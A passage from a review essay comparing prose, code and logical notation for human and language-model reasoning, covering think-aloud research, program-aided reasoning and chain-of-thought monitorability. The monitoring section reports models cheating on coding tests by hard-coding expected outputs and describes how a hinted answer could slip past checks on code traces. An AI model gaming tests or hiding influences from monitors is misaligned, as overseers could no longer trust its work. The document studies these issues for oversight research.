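| Multiply the values | Remember that 7 × 2 = 14 | Remember that 7 × 2 = 14 |
| Attach the power | Write 14 in the hundreds place: 1,400 | Remember the symbols for 14 hundreds: MCCCC |

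In the Arabic system, the three steps that involve powers of ten depend on the digits' positions, which a reader can see. In their count, Zhang and Norman compare Arabic numerals with ancient Greek ones. A single Greek letter stands for a whole amount such as 300, so the reader has to do all five steps mentally. Roman numerals have much the same problem, because the reader has to know each symbol's power of ten from its shape.

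The other three products are 490, 60 and 21, which brings the total to 1,971. The Roman system is arguably easier for this final addition, so a notation can suit one operation and hinder another. You pool the symbols in MCCCC, CCCCLXXXX, LX and XXI, then swap five Xs for an L, two Ls for a C and five Cs for a D. This gives MDCCCCLXXI, and you don't need to know any sums by heart.

Zhang and Norman's 1993 paper analyses the task and reports no experiment. It identifies where Roman numerals should require extra effort, but not how much slower or less accurate they make people.

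### Probabilities and frequencies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, tested people on problems that require Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. In one problem, a woman of forty who attends routine screening has a 1% probability of having breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram is 80% if she has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. Her mammogram is positive, and participants had to estimate the probability that she has cancer.

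The answer is the probability of having cancer and testing positive, divided by the probability of testing positive at all:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%

The same problem can be stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. That makes 103 positive tests, 8 of them from women with cancer, so the answer is 8/103, again about 7.8%. The calculation needs one addition and one division. You can ignore how rare the disease is, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it.

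The probability version is difficult for experts too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1982 report in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer to such a problem between 70% and 80%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students in Salzburg who did not know Bayes' theorem. Each student did every problem in two versions, a week apart. Some versions gave three pieces of information, as above, while others gave only two, such as that 103 of every 1,000 women test positive and 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive. The students wrote down their working, and the researchers counted a solution as Bayesian only if the answer was right and the working showed a valid method. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the researchers' counts of answers.

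| Version | Bayesian solutions | Method could not be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, three pieces | 16% | 27% |
| Probabilities, two pieces | 28% | 12% |
| Frequencies, three pieces | 46% | 20% |
| Frequencies, two pieces | 50% | 7% |

Frequencies helped a lot, and so did giving probabilities in fewer pieces. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could also identify the students' methods more often in the frequency versions. This is suggestive for monitoring, but it may not mean that working in frequencies is more legible, because students didn't have to write anything if they guessed, and they probably guessed more on the harder versions.

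When the working was clear, it showed which mistake a student had made. Some students multiplied the 1% by the 80% and stopped, which ignores the women who test positive without having cancer. Others gave the 80% as their answer.

Most people fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems even when the numbers are given as frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which the average success rate was 4% with probabilities and 24% with frequencies. To find out what goes wrong, they gave 180 German university students one problem in each format and asked for all their calculations. 49% of students converted the frequency problem into probabilities, while only 18% converted the probability problem into frequencies.

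| Format given | Format used in the calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Frequencies | 61% |
| Probabilities | Frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |
| Frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

The format students worked in mattered far more than the format of the question. An experimenter who controls only how a problem is presented can therefore misjudge the effect of a notation, because people may be reasoning in a different notation. However, the students chose their own format, and those who already understood the problem may have been more likely to choose frequencies. General mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the choice, since a subgroup with stronger mathematical training got many more answers right but used frequencies about as often as the rest. Weber and colleagues attribute the choice to habit, because German schools mostly teach students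 to calculate with probabilities.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offer two explanations for why frequencies help. One is that they make the arithmetic simpler. The other is that people encountered events one at a time for most of their history, so their minds evolved to handle counts and not percentages. A rival explanation is that frequencies make it obvious which groups contain which others, such as that the group of 10 women includes the 8.

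*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews evidence that people can succeed at Bayesian reasoning without frequencies. In one training experiment, students learned about equally well whether the materials, which included diagrams, were worded in frequencies or chances. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* (Stegmüller and colleagues, 2024) studied joint probabilities, such as the probability that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people did better with probabilities than with frequencies in three of the five display formats, because the probability versions stated the joint probability directly while the frequency versions required people to combine counts. This reversal fits the arithmetic explanation better than the evolutionary one.

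### When the best notation depends on the reasoner

*The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) found that beginning algebra students solved simple story problems more successfully than matching equations. For example, a story problem might ask for the hourly wage of a waiter who works 6 hours, gets $54 in tips, and takes home $120. The matching equation is 6x + 54 = 120. Algebra teachers often start with equations because they assume story problems are harder.

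Familiarity with wages and tips can't fully explain the difference. Koedinger and Nathan trace much of it to students' trouble understanding the symbols. A student who can't read 6x as "six times some number" may still subtract the tips from the total and divide the rest by six to get $11. Booth and Koedinger repeated the comparison in 2011 and again found an advantage for text in every group of students they tested.

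Later experiments with college students confirmed the advantage for simple problems but found the opposite for harder ones in which the unknown appears twice. A student can solve 6x + 54 = 120 by working backwards from 120 one step at a time. That method fails if x is on both sides, and rearranging symbols is then much easier than keeping track of a story.

Experts can misjudge which notation other people will find easier. In *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked teachers and researchers to rank problems by difficulty. The rankings differed systematically from students' results and closely matched the order implied by textbooks.

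How much frequencies help also depends on skill. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. Prior training can matter too. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which South Korean medical students learned either to draw frequency trees or to use the probability formula. About 86% of answers were correct after either kind of training. Students with no previous instruction benefited more from the trees, while those who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it.

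Beginners do better with a notation that is easy to read, while people with more practice can benefit from one that is harder to read but easier to manipulate.

### Voicing thoughts and explaining them

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage asked for written working partly because diagrams and calculations are hard to put into speech. Most research on people's reasoning has still relied on speech, and the standard justification for this comes from *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980). It proposes that people who think aloud say what they are attending to in short-term memory, the small store that holds information in use.

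Ericsson and Simon distinguish thinking aloud from explaining. Someone multiplying 36 by 4 aloud might say "four sixes, twenty-four, carry two, twelve, fourteen, one hundred and forty-four". They need these intermediate results anyway. If an experimenter asks why they started with the 6, they have to find a reason that may have played no part in the calculation. Ericsson and Simon therefore predict that thinking aloud may slow people down but shouldn't change how they solve a problem, while explaining can change it.

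Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, tested the prediction by pooling 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who did the same task silently. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was r = −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did better than silent participants, so the request changed how they worked. Thinking aloud and explaining both tended to make tasks take longer.

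The near-zero effect is good evidence that thinking aloud leaves performance intact. It doesn't show that the words are a complete or accurate record, since someone could solve a problem normally while leaving half the steps unsaid. Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that the record has gaps, because people can't voice a process that never reaches their attention. Asking people to explain their thinking might fill some of the gaps, but it also changes how they reason.

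### Problems that speech may disrupt

In *Thoughts Beyond Words* (1993), Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks challenged the claim that thinking aloud is harmless. They studied insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. A standard example is to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three. People who thought aloud solved fewer insight problems than people who worked silently, but speaking did not harm their performance on problems they could solve by step-by-step logic. Schooler and colleagues concluded that insight depends on processes that people can't put into words, and that speaking interferes with them.

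Later experiments weakened this conclusion. Fleck and Weisberg (2004) found no such harm when people thought aloud while solving the candle problem, in which they have to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) pointed out that many insight problems, like the coin triangle, are also spatial, and tested the effects of insight and spatial content separately. Thinking aloud was more harmful for spatial problems than for verbal ones, but no more harmful for insight problems than for non-insight problems.

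The difficulty may therefore lie in translating shapes into words. This is uncertain, because Fox and colleagues still found no overall effect after accounting for whether tasks were mainly visual. Thinking aloud is probably safe for most verbal and numerical tasks, but this is less certain for spatial ones.

### Mistaken reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when an interviewer suggested it.

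Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described, and found that the two were often very similar. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people tend to explain their behaviour as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly cause it. Such an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

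Smith and Miller (1978) replied that this standard was unfair. The experimenters knew that position mattered because they had compared the choices of many shoppers, whereas each shopper had seen only one choice. The denials are also hard to interpret. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the shoppers habitually looked through everything before choosing, and a shopper who did that might honestly and fairly accurately say that being on the right was not the reason.

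Ericsson and Simon attribute the problem to the question, which asked shoppers afterward for a cause they may never have attended to, so they had to infer one. Nisbett and Wilson's examples are therefore compatible with accurate thinking aloud. A shopper who had spoken while handling the stockings might have described looking closely at the knit and preferring the last pair, without mentioning position. Even if every word of that record was true, an overseer would learn little from it about whether position had influenced the choice.

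### What is specific to people

Ericsson and Simon argue that spoken thoughts can be trusted because people attend to a small amount of information at a time, and much of it is already in words or easy to put into words. This argument depends on how human memory works, so it gives no reason to trust reports from a reasoner whose memory works differently.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers likens a language model's chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, with the spoken steps feeding back into the reasoning. He writes that thinking out loud often, but not always, gives some insight into how people reason. He hopes for something similar from models but cites the 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues as a reason for caution.

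A model's written reasoning is more like a person's written working than like thinking aloud. Written steps often make a model more accurate, whereas thinking aloud has almost no effect on how well people perform. Most people in the thinking-aloud experiments could keep their intermediate results in mind without saying them. Someone multiplying 73 by 27 on paper usually relies on the written figures and would have much more trouble if they lost the paper halfway through.

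Some notation effects also depend on human learning. German students turned frequencies into probabilities because of what they had practised at school, and the evolutionary explanation for why frequencies help, if right, concerns human ancestors. The arithmetic explanation is more general, because 8/(8 + 95) takes fewer operations than the probability formula, whoever does the calculation.

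## Code compared with natural language

A model that reasons in natural language has to do the arithmetic as well as set it up, but most early systems that reasoned in code left the arithmetic to an interpreter. Their results therefore mixed the effect of reasoning in code with the effect of having an interpreter do the arithmetic.

### Early gains from writing programs

In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had language models answer mathematics and finance questions by writing a mix of text and Python, which an interpreter ran. The average gain over an English chain of thought was about 12% across eight sets of questions. *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, describes much the same method. In Chain of Code, a later system for which large gains were also reported, an interpreter ran the lines it could and the model simulated the rest, such as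 a line that judged whether a sentence was sarcastic.

*PAL* includes an early attempt to separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it. The method solved 72.0% of problems when an interpreter ran the program, and 23.2% when the model wrote the program but had to give the answer itself. The interpreter evidently made a big difference, but this was a harsh test of code as a medium because the model had to answer straight after writing the program, without the intermediate results that an English chain of thought would have included.

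Accuracy also depended on writing the program in steps. When the example programs in the prompt were single-line expressions, accuracy fell to about the level of answering without any reasoning, even though the interpreter still did the arithmetic. The model seems to work out how to set up the problem as it writes the steps, much as it does when it reasons in English.

### Separating the program from the interpreter

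*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison. In the prose condition, the prompt forbade code. In the simulated-code condition, the model wrote a Python program, worked through it in words and gave the answer it expected the program to return. In the executed-code condition, the researchers ran that same program. Simulated code differs from prose in medium, and from executed code only in whether the model or Python runs the program.

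The 40 tasks all had answers that a computer could check. They included arithmetic, sorting, text search and finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Six models attempted each of 1,113 problems three times in every condition.

| Condition | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | Model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | Python | 48.84% |

Simulated code was on average 0.15 percentage points more accurate than prose (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61), so the medium had almost no effect on average accuracy. Running the programs in Python added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71).

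The simulated and executed conditions used the same programs, so Tong and colleagues could check where the gain came from. In 33.08% of cases, running the program in Python gave the right answer but the model's simulation gave a wrong one. In 1.61% of cases, the program crashed or gave a wrong answer but the model still answered correctly. The model may have worked out some of these answers directly from the question, since nothing forced it to follow its own program. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether models rely on code more than on prose.

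Python's advantage was largest on the hardest optimisation problems, where executed code scored 69.7% and simulated code 16.8%. Part of this gap may exist because the Python environment included a library for solving optimisation problems, and a program that calls such a library gives the model no steps to simulate.

Every condition scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, some of which involved sorting. Python can easily sort a list, so these failures may have more to do with how the models had to present their answers than with reasoning. The ten tasks supplied only 106 of the 1,113 problems, so they don't affect the overall result much.

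Individual models also varied somewhat around the average. GPT-4o mini did 1.2 points worse with simulated code than with prose, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Codestral, a model built for programming, did 0.8 points better with simulated code, though that could be chance. Training on code may matter a little, but these differences are far smaller than the effect of the interpreter.

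### Newer models

Most of the six models were small or already old by 2026. Tong and colleagues also ran smaller tests on two coding models, Qwen3-Coder and Grok Code Fast 1, and on two more capable general models. The table gives the accuracy they reported and the numbers of correct and scored answers.

| Model | Prose | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% (104 of 344) | 27% (94 of 350) | 56% (168 of 299) |
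| Grok Code Fast 1 | 48% (167 of 350) | 48% (167 of 350) | 56% (159 of 284) |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% (149 of 350) | 41% (145 of 350) | 54% (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% (174 of 330) | 73% (116 of 158) | 78% (107 of 138) |

Prose and simulated code were again close for three of the four models. Opus 4.6 looks much better with code, but the researchers scored only 158 of its 350 answers in the simulated condition, apparently because they could not parse the others. If every missing answer counts as wrong, Opus gets 50% with prose, 33% with simulated code and 31% with executed code. That puts prose ahead, so the Opus figures are weak evidence either way.

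Python's advantage over simulated code is also smaller for most of these models. It is about 13 points for GPT-5.4 and about 8 for Grok. If missing answers count as wrong, it falls to about 9 points for GPT-5.4 and disappears for Grok. This makes sense, because a model that makes fewer mistakes when it steps through a program has less to gain from an interpreter. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and someone would need to repeat the comparison on those.

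### Why prose might not beat code

Tong and colleagues also prove a theorem about when code should do at least as well as prose. They separate the core of a trace, which determines the answer, from its surface details. For a program that fills in a table one entry at a time, the core is the rule for each entry and the starting values, and the surface details include variable names. Prose can express the same core in many more ways, such as "reuse previous states" or "work backward from the target".

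The key assumption is that prose has all the surface variation of code plus some extra wording, and that this wording carries no information about the answer. Now suppose that a predictor estimates the answer from a weighted sum of the trace's features. If there is one surface feature and the predictor gives it weight *v*, the expected squared errors are:

- Code: core error + *v*² × (variance of code's surface details)
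- Prose: core error + *v*² × (variance of code's surface details + variance of the extra wording)

A variance can't be negative, so the error for prose is at least as large as the error for code, whatever *v* is. The full proof applies the same reasoning to many features at once.

The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions. If both media contain the same core and prose only adds noise, prose can't do better. The theorem also assumes that one predictor uses the same weights for both media, whereas a real model may have been trained more on one of them. It does not imply that code will do better, since a predictor that ignores surface details (*v* = 0) does equally well with both.

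To test whether prose adds anything useful, the researchers had models translate their programs into prose. They then gave each model the question with either the translation or the original prose reasoning. Both improved accuracy over the question alone. The difference between them was not statistically significant, though this does not show that they are equal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with the translation and 56.5% with the original prose.

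A smaller run with Haiku varied the number of worked examples given to the translator. The translation scored 13 points below the original prose with no examples and about 6 points below with five, so some of the gap came from poor translation. The rest may exist because a prose trace often contains results that the model has already calculated, while a program contains only instructions for calculating them. The assumption that prose adds nothing useful is therefore doubtful even on these tasks, where everything that matters can in principle go into a program.

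### Problems that favour one medium

On other tasks, much of what matters is hard to put into code. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger et al., 2026) studies visual puzzles called Bongard problems. Each puzzle shows six drawings that fit one rule and six that fit a contrasting one (for example, triangles and quadrilaterals), and the solver has to find the rule.

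In one test, the researchers told a model the rule, showed it five labelled pairs of drawings and asked it to label another pair. The model either reasoned in prose or wrote Python programs to classify the drawings. A combined method used the programs if any of them got at least 90% of the labelled drawings right, and used prose otherwise. The table shows accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Type of rule | Prose | Programs | Combined |
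|---|---|---|---|
| General concept | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| Number | 88% | 76% | 83% |
| Similarity between objects | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Size | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| Spatial arrangement | 74% | 79% | 82% |
| All problems | 84% | 82% | 87% |

Programs worked well for spatial rules, which are often geometric. They did badly on rules about number, probably because many of those puzzles require dividing each drawing into parts in a different way, which is hard to write as one procedure. The combined method did best overall but was worse than prose alone on rules about number and size. When Claude had to find the rules from scratch, the combined method raised the number of puzzles it solved from 44 to 51, compared with 47 for the average person.

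These results compare whole methods more than they compare media. A program that separates elongated shapes from compact ones needs an exact cut-off, and an optimiser found that cut-off by trying values on the labelled drawings. The model could also revise programs that failed, whereas prose had neither kind of help. Programming skill mattered as well, since GPT-4o scored 73% with programs and 78% with prose.

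School mathematics problems show a similar split. *ACED* (Lu, Geng and Luo, 2026) compares two Qwen models of the same size, one writing prose and the other writing programs for an interpreter, using each model's most common answer out of 16 for each problem. Of 1,319 problems, only the program-writing model was right on 129 and only the prose-writing model on 92. Exact arithmetic could explain many of the 129, and some of the 92 may be problems where the program performed the wrong calculation.

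### Whether executed code is faithful by construction

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model writes a program and the answer comes from running it, so the answer has to depend on the program. In one example, a car park has three cars and two more arrive. The model breaks the problem into smaller questions, writes them as English comments, and adds lines of Python that answer them. An interpreter runs the Python and gets 5. The method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks.

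Lyu and colleagues argue that such a trace is guaranteed to explain faithfully how the answer came about. They contrast it with an ordinary chain of thought that leads to the answer 0 although 0 appears nowhere in the reasoning. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that, in their puzzles, a model's explanation can be that it is separating spirals from other shapes when it is relying on some other feature, but a program that classifies the drawings has to apply the rule written in it.

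The guarantee covers only the step from program to answer. The earlier step, from question to program, determines what the question is taken to mean and how it is solved, and Lyu and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim to make that step interpretable.

One word problem in Lu and colleagues' study shows what can go wrong. Pete's contact lenses come in boxes of 90, and a box lasts 45 days. Each box costs $100, less a 10% discount. If Pete buys two boxes, how much does each pair of lenses cost?

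Two boxes cost $180 and contain 180 lenses, which make 90 pairs, so a pair costs $2. Thirteen of the model's 16 programs gave the price of a single lens. A program with this mistake might look like this:

```python
cost = 2 * 100 * 0.90
lenses = 2 * 90
print(cost / lenses)
```

Python runs the program without an error and prints 1.0. The program is a completely accurate record of how the answer was produced, by dividing $180 by 180 lenses. But that gives the dollars per lens, and the question was about pairs. A reader needs to see the question to find this mistake, and even then can't tell why the model made it.

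On another problem, all 16 programs subtracted one day of driving when the question required four, so agreement between programs doesn't rule out a shared misreading. When Tong and colleagues sorted their failed executions by cause, about 70% had run but returned a wrong answer, and the rest had crashed, contained a syntax error or run out of time.

The same limit applies when a logic solver replaces Python. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes the solver's reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", and *HyperLogic* (2026) warns that a solver can run correctly and still give an answer that doesn't fit the original text. The *Logic-LM* condition is about correctness rather than faithfulness, though, because a wrong program can still be a faithful record of the calculation that produced a wrong answer.

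The English comments in a program are less reliable than the code because Python ignores them. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues also did not require the comments to match the code. A comment could describe the price per pair above a line that calculates the price per lens. Readers who can't program would have to rely on the comments.

A program can also contain facts that the model supplied from memory. In Lyu and colleagues' method, a model asked whether a pear would sink in water writes down the density of each, and a logic program compares them. If a hint in the prompt pushed the model towards "yes", the model could write a density for the pear higher than water's, and the program would return "yes" without any sign of the hint.

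Even so, execution limits where such an influence can go unnoticed. In prose, a hint can change the answer at any point, including the last line, regardless of the earlier steps. When a program computes the answer, the hint has to act through the program's formulas and values, all of which an overseer can inspect. Simple checks also catch the crudest cases. Lu and colleagues rejected programs that only returned a fixed number, such as `print(0.072)` for the television problem, and programs that ignored most of the numbers in the question. A model could still pass these checks by combining the numbers in whatever way produces an answer it had already chosen.

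### What a monitor can learn from code

Code allows an overseer some checks that English doesn't. Fu, Wei and colleagues, in their survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), recommend code as the link between a model and its surroundings, partly because other software can run it and inspect its intermediate steps. An overseer can also change a program's inputs and run it again. In the contact lens program, doubling the price of a box doubles the answer, and a quick search shows that the program never uses the 45 days. With prose, the overseer would have to ask the model to reason again and could get a different argument.

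But Fu and colleagues exclude human intent and a model's unwritten reasoning from what they count as code. This matters for monitoring because whether an action is misconduct often depends on why the model did it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. The contact lens program is legible and covers all the arithmetic, but not the decision to calculate the price of a single lens.

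The gap could be more serious for an agent that writes software. Suppose the agent is asked to repair a function but instead adds code that returns stored answers for the three inputs in the test file. If it reasons in English, it might write that a real repair is too difficult and that the tests check only three inputs. The code alone shows that the function treats three inputs differently, which could be cheating or a legitimate way to handle unusual cases.

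Experiments that hide a model's English reasoning from a monitor suggest that the English helps the monitor a lot. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor given both the model's English reasoning and its actions caught substantially more of the cheating than one given only the actions. OpenAI's later evaluations found the same advantage.

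*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse without the reasoning. It tested small models that pass information through the same layers several times before writing each token. In some examples, the reasoning explicitly linked the answer to a cue in the prompt, but the final answer omitted this link, even though the instructions had asked for a brief explanation. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate the problem, which did not occur consistently.

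All of these experiments compare having the reasoning with not having it, so they provide only indirect evidence about reasoning written in code. Code that an agent writes to work something out might include intermediate calculations and abandoned attempts, so it would probably reveal more than the code the agent submits. It would probably reveal less about motives than English reasoning would, because Python has no obvious place for them except in variable names and comments, and comments are themselves written in English.

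No study appears to have directly tested how well monitors or people detect misconduct in reasoning written as code. Lyu and colleagues had people rate how plausible their mixed traces were, but those ratings don't measure detection. A direct test could use Tong and colleagues' three conditions. An experimenter could add hints to the questions, collect traces in prose, simulated code and executed code, and ask the same monitor to identify which answers the hints had changed. Removing the comments from some of the programs would show how much the monitor could detect from the code alone.

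## Logical notation, fixed formats and shorthand

Logical notation separates an argument's form from its subject more fully than Python does. The table shows one syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, in three media.

| Medium | Argument |
|---|---|
| English | Only members can vote. Ann can vote. So Ann is a member. |
| First-order logic | ∀x (CanVote(x) → Member(x)); CanVote(ann); therefore Member(ann) |
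| Half-symbolic | Let V(x) mean that x can vote and M(x) that x is a member. Only members can vote, so V(x) → M(x). Ann can vote, so V(Ann). Therefore M(Ann): Ann is a member. |

In first-order logic, ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". A logic solver can derive the conclusion from the two premises without any information about voting. No solver can run the half-symbolic version, but that version keeps each formula next to its source sentence.

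That helps a reader, because "only" is easy to translate backwards. Suppose a model writes Member(x) → CanVote(x), which means every member can vote. A solver will correctly report that these premises don't settle whether Ann is a member, since non-members might be able to vote too. Someone who reads only the formulas will see nothing wrong with them. In the half-symbolic version, the reversed arrow would come right after "only members can vote".

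### Handing the reasoning to a solver

*Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) lists Logic-LM and LINC (both 2023) among the earlier systems in which a language model translates a question into logic and a solver works out the answer. Logic-LM used different notations and solvers for different kinds of problem, and the model could revise its translation. SymbCoT (2024) kept the notation but dropped the solver, so the model translated the problem, derived the answer and checked its own steps.

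*Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four formats on 66 tasks. In the text format, the model reasoned in prose and answered by itself. In the other three, it wrote a Python program, logical statements for the Z3 solver, or a list of variables and constraints for a constraint solver. An outside program then computed the answer, and the model could revise its code over three rounds.

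| Model | Text | Python | Z3 | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 64.0% | 54.5% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63.4% | 54.0% | 42.5% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.0% |

The text format did better than the other three, even though they had an external executor to help with the derivations. Unlike Tong and colleagues' simulated-code condition for Python, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the notation from that of the executor, but the executor should have favoured the three formats that did worse.

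Some of the loss came from code that didn't run. GPT-4o's Z3 code ran 87% of the time. If every failed run was scored as a wrong answer, the code that ran was right about 62% of the time, still below the score for text. The same calculation puts Python at about 70%, slightly above text, though the code may have failed on harder-than-average questions.

Lack of training in the formats explains some of the remaining gap. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on verified solutions in all four formats. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 37% with constraints, but only from 50% to 53% with text. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did well in every format without this training.

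The best format also depended on the task. These are the formats in which GPT-4o did best:

| Format | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Text | Humour and sarcasm, puzzles about language, inferring a rule or an explanation, school mathematics |
| Python | Sorting words, completing nested brackets, tracking objects as they change places |
| Z3 | Spotting formal fallacies, applying strict logical rules, identifying geometric shapes |
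| Constraints | Law school admission puzzles, which list many conditions |

The result for school mathematics contradicts earlier studies, which found that programs did better. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because newer models have trained on a lot of mathematics written in prose, and because the earlier studies tuned their methods to mathematical tasks.

### Swapped nouns and missing facts

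Implausible premises should at least have little effect on a solver. Given that Ann can vote, "Only members can vote" implies that she is a member. If the rule becomes "Only teapots can vote", it implies that she is a teapot, but a model that relies on its knowledge of the world may reject that conclusion.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested this with 81 problems in which earlier researchers had swapped key nouns for implausible ones. Five models attempted the original and swapped versions, either with an ordinary chain of thought or with LINC, which gives a solver the model's translation of the problem into logic. Each model answered each problem ten times, and its most common answer counted as its final one.

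| Model | CoT, original | CoT, swapped | LINC, original | LINC, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 62% | 60% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88% | 86% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89% | 90% | 70% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93% | 90% | 69% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 73% | 60% | 56% |

LINC's accuracy never changed significantly, whereas chain-of-thought accuracy fell by about 26 points with Mistral and 20 with Llama. But chain of thought was still more accurate than LINC on the swapped problems in all five models. LINC was steady partly because it made many mistakes whatever the nouns were. The test could also have missed small effects because it had only 81 problems, so four problems make up five percentage points.

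On a larger set of 204 ordinary problems, chain of thought again beat LINC in every model, by 3 to 20 points. Bansal and colleagues then had the models reason in prose before translating each premise. The models evidently needed some ordinary language to write good logic, since this step raised Llama's accuracy from 58% to 68%, close to the 71% it reached with chain of thought alone.

Even a perfect translation may not give a solver enough information to reach an answer. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat et al., 2026) gives an example from a children's reading exercise. The passage describes the arctic fox as brown in summer and white in winter, and the question is whether its coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. A solver returns "unknown" because the passage doesn't state that white surfaces reflect light,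 a fact that a person fills in without noticing. The paper's method has a language model propose such facts until the solver can finish. These facts become part of the written record, so an overseer can inspect assumptions that a prose argument might have left out.

### Half-symbolic reasoning

Half-symbolic methods try to gain some of the precision of logic without translating everything. Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions*, propose one called QuaSAR, which uses a single prompt and no solver. It tells the model to work in four steps:

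1. Abstraction: pick out the relevant predicates, variables and constants, such as V, M and Ann.
2. Formalisation: restate the problem in a mixture of symbols and ordinary language.
3. Explanation: reason step by step with that mixture.
4. Answering: give the final answer in a set form.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate QuaSAR was than an ordinary chain of thought, calculated from the accuracies that Ranaldi and colleagues report.

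| Task | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +3.1 | +5.1 | −1.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +2.0 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | +6.7 | +0.3 | +6.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (exam questions) | +2.1 | +3.7 | +4.0 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | +2.8 | +15.4 | +5.9 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | +5.2 | +7.3 | +8.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | +4.7 | +7.8 | +5.0 |

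GPT-4o's gains average 3.8 points, not the 8% in the paper's introduction, but they are fairly consistent. Oddly, all three models had larger average gains on GPQA and DROP, the two tasks that Ranaldi and colleagues class as natural language, than on the five they class as symbolic.

It is therefore unclear how much the symbols themselves helped. Leaving out the formalisation step lowered GPT-4o's average score across five tasks by 3.5 points, which would cancel the whole gain on those tasks. But leaving out the last step, which only sets the form of the answer, lowered it by 2.5 points. Removing almost anything from the prompt seems to lower the score, so a prompt with four equally detailed steps and no symbols would be a better control.

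Ranaldi and colleagues also tested robustness. When they shuffled the options in the exam questions, GPT-4o lost a little over one point with a chain of thought and nothing with QuaSAR. On altered versions of the school mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 4.7 points with a chain of thought and 1.2 with QuaSAR, while Llama-3-70B lost 1.6 and 0.6 points respectively. Scores fell less with QuaSAR each time, but the differences are small.

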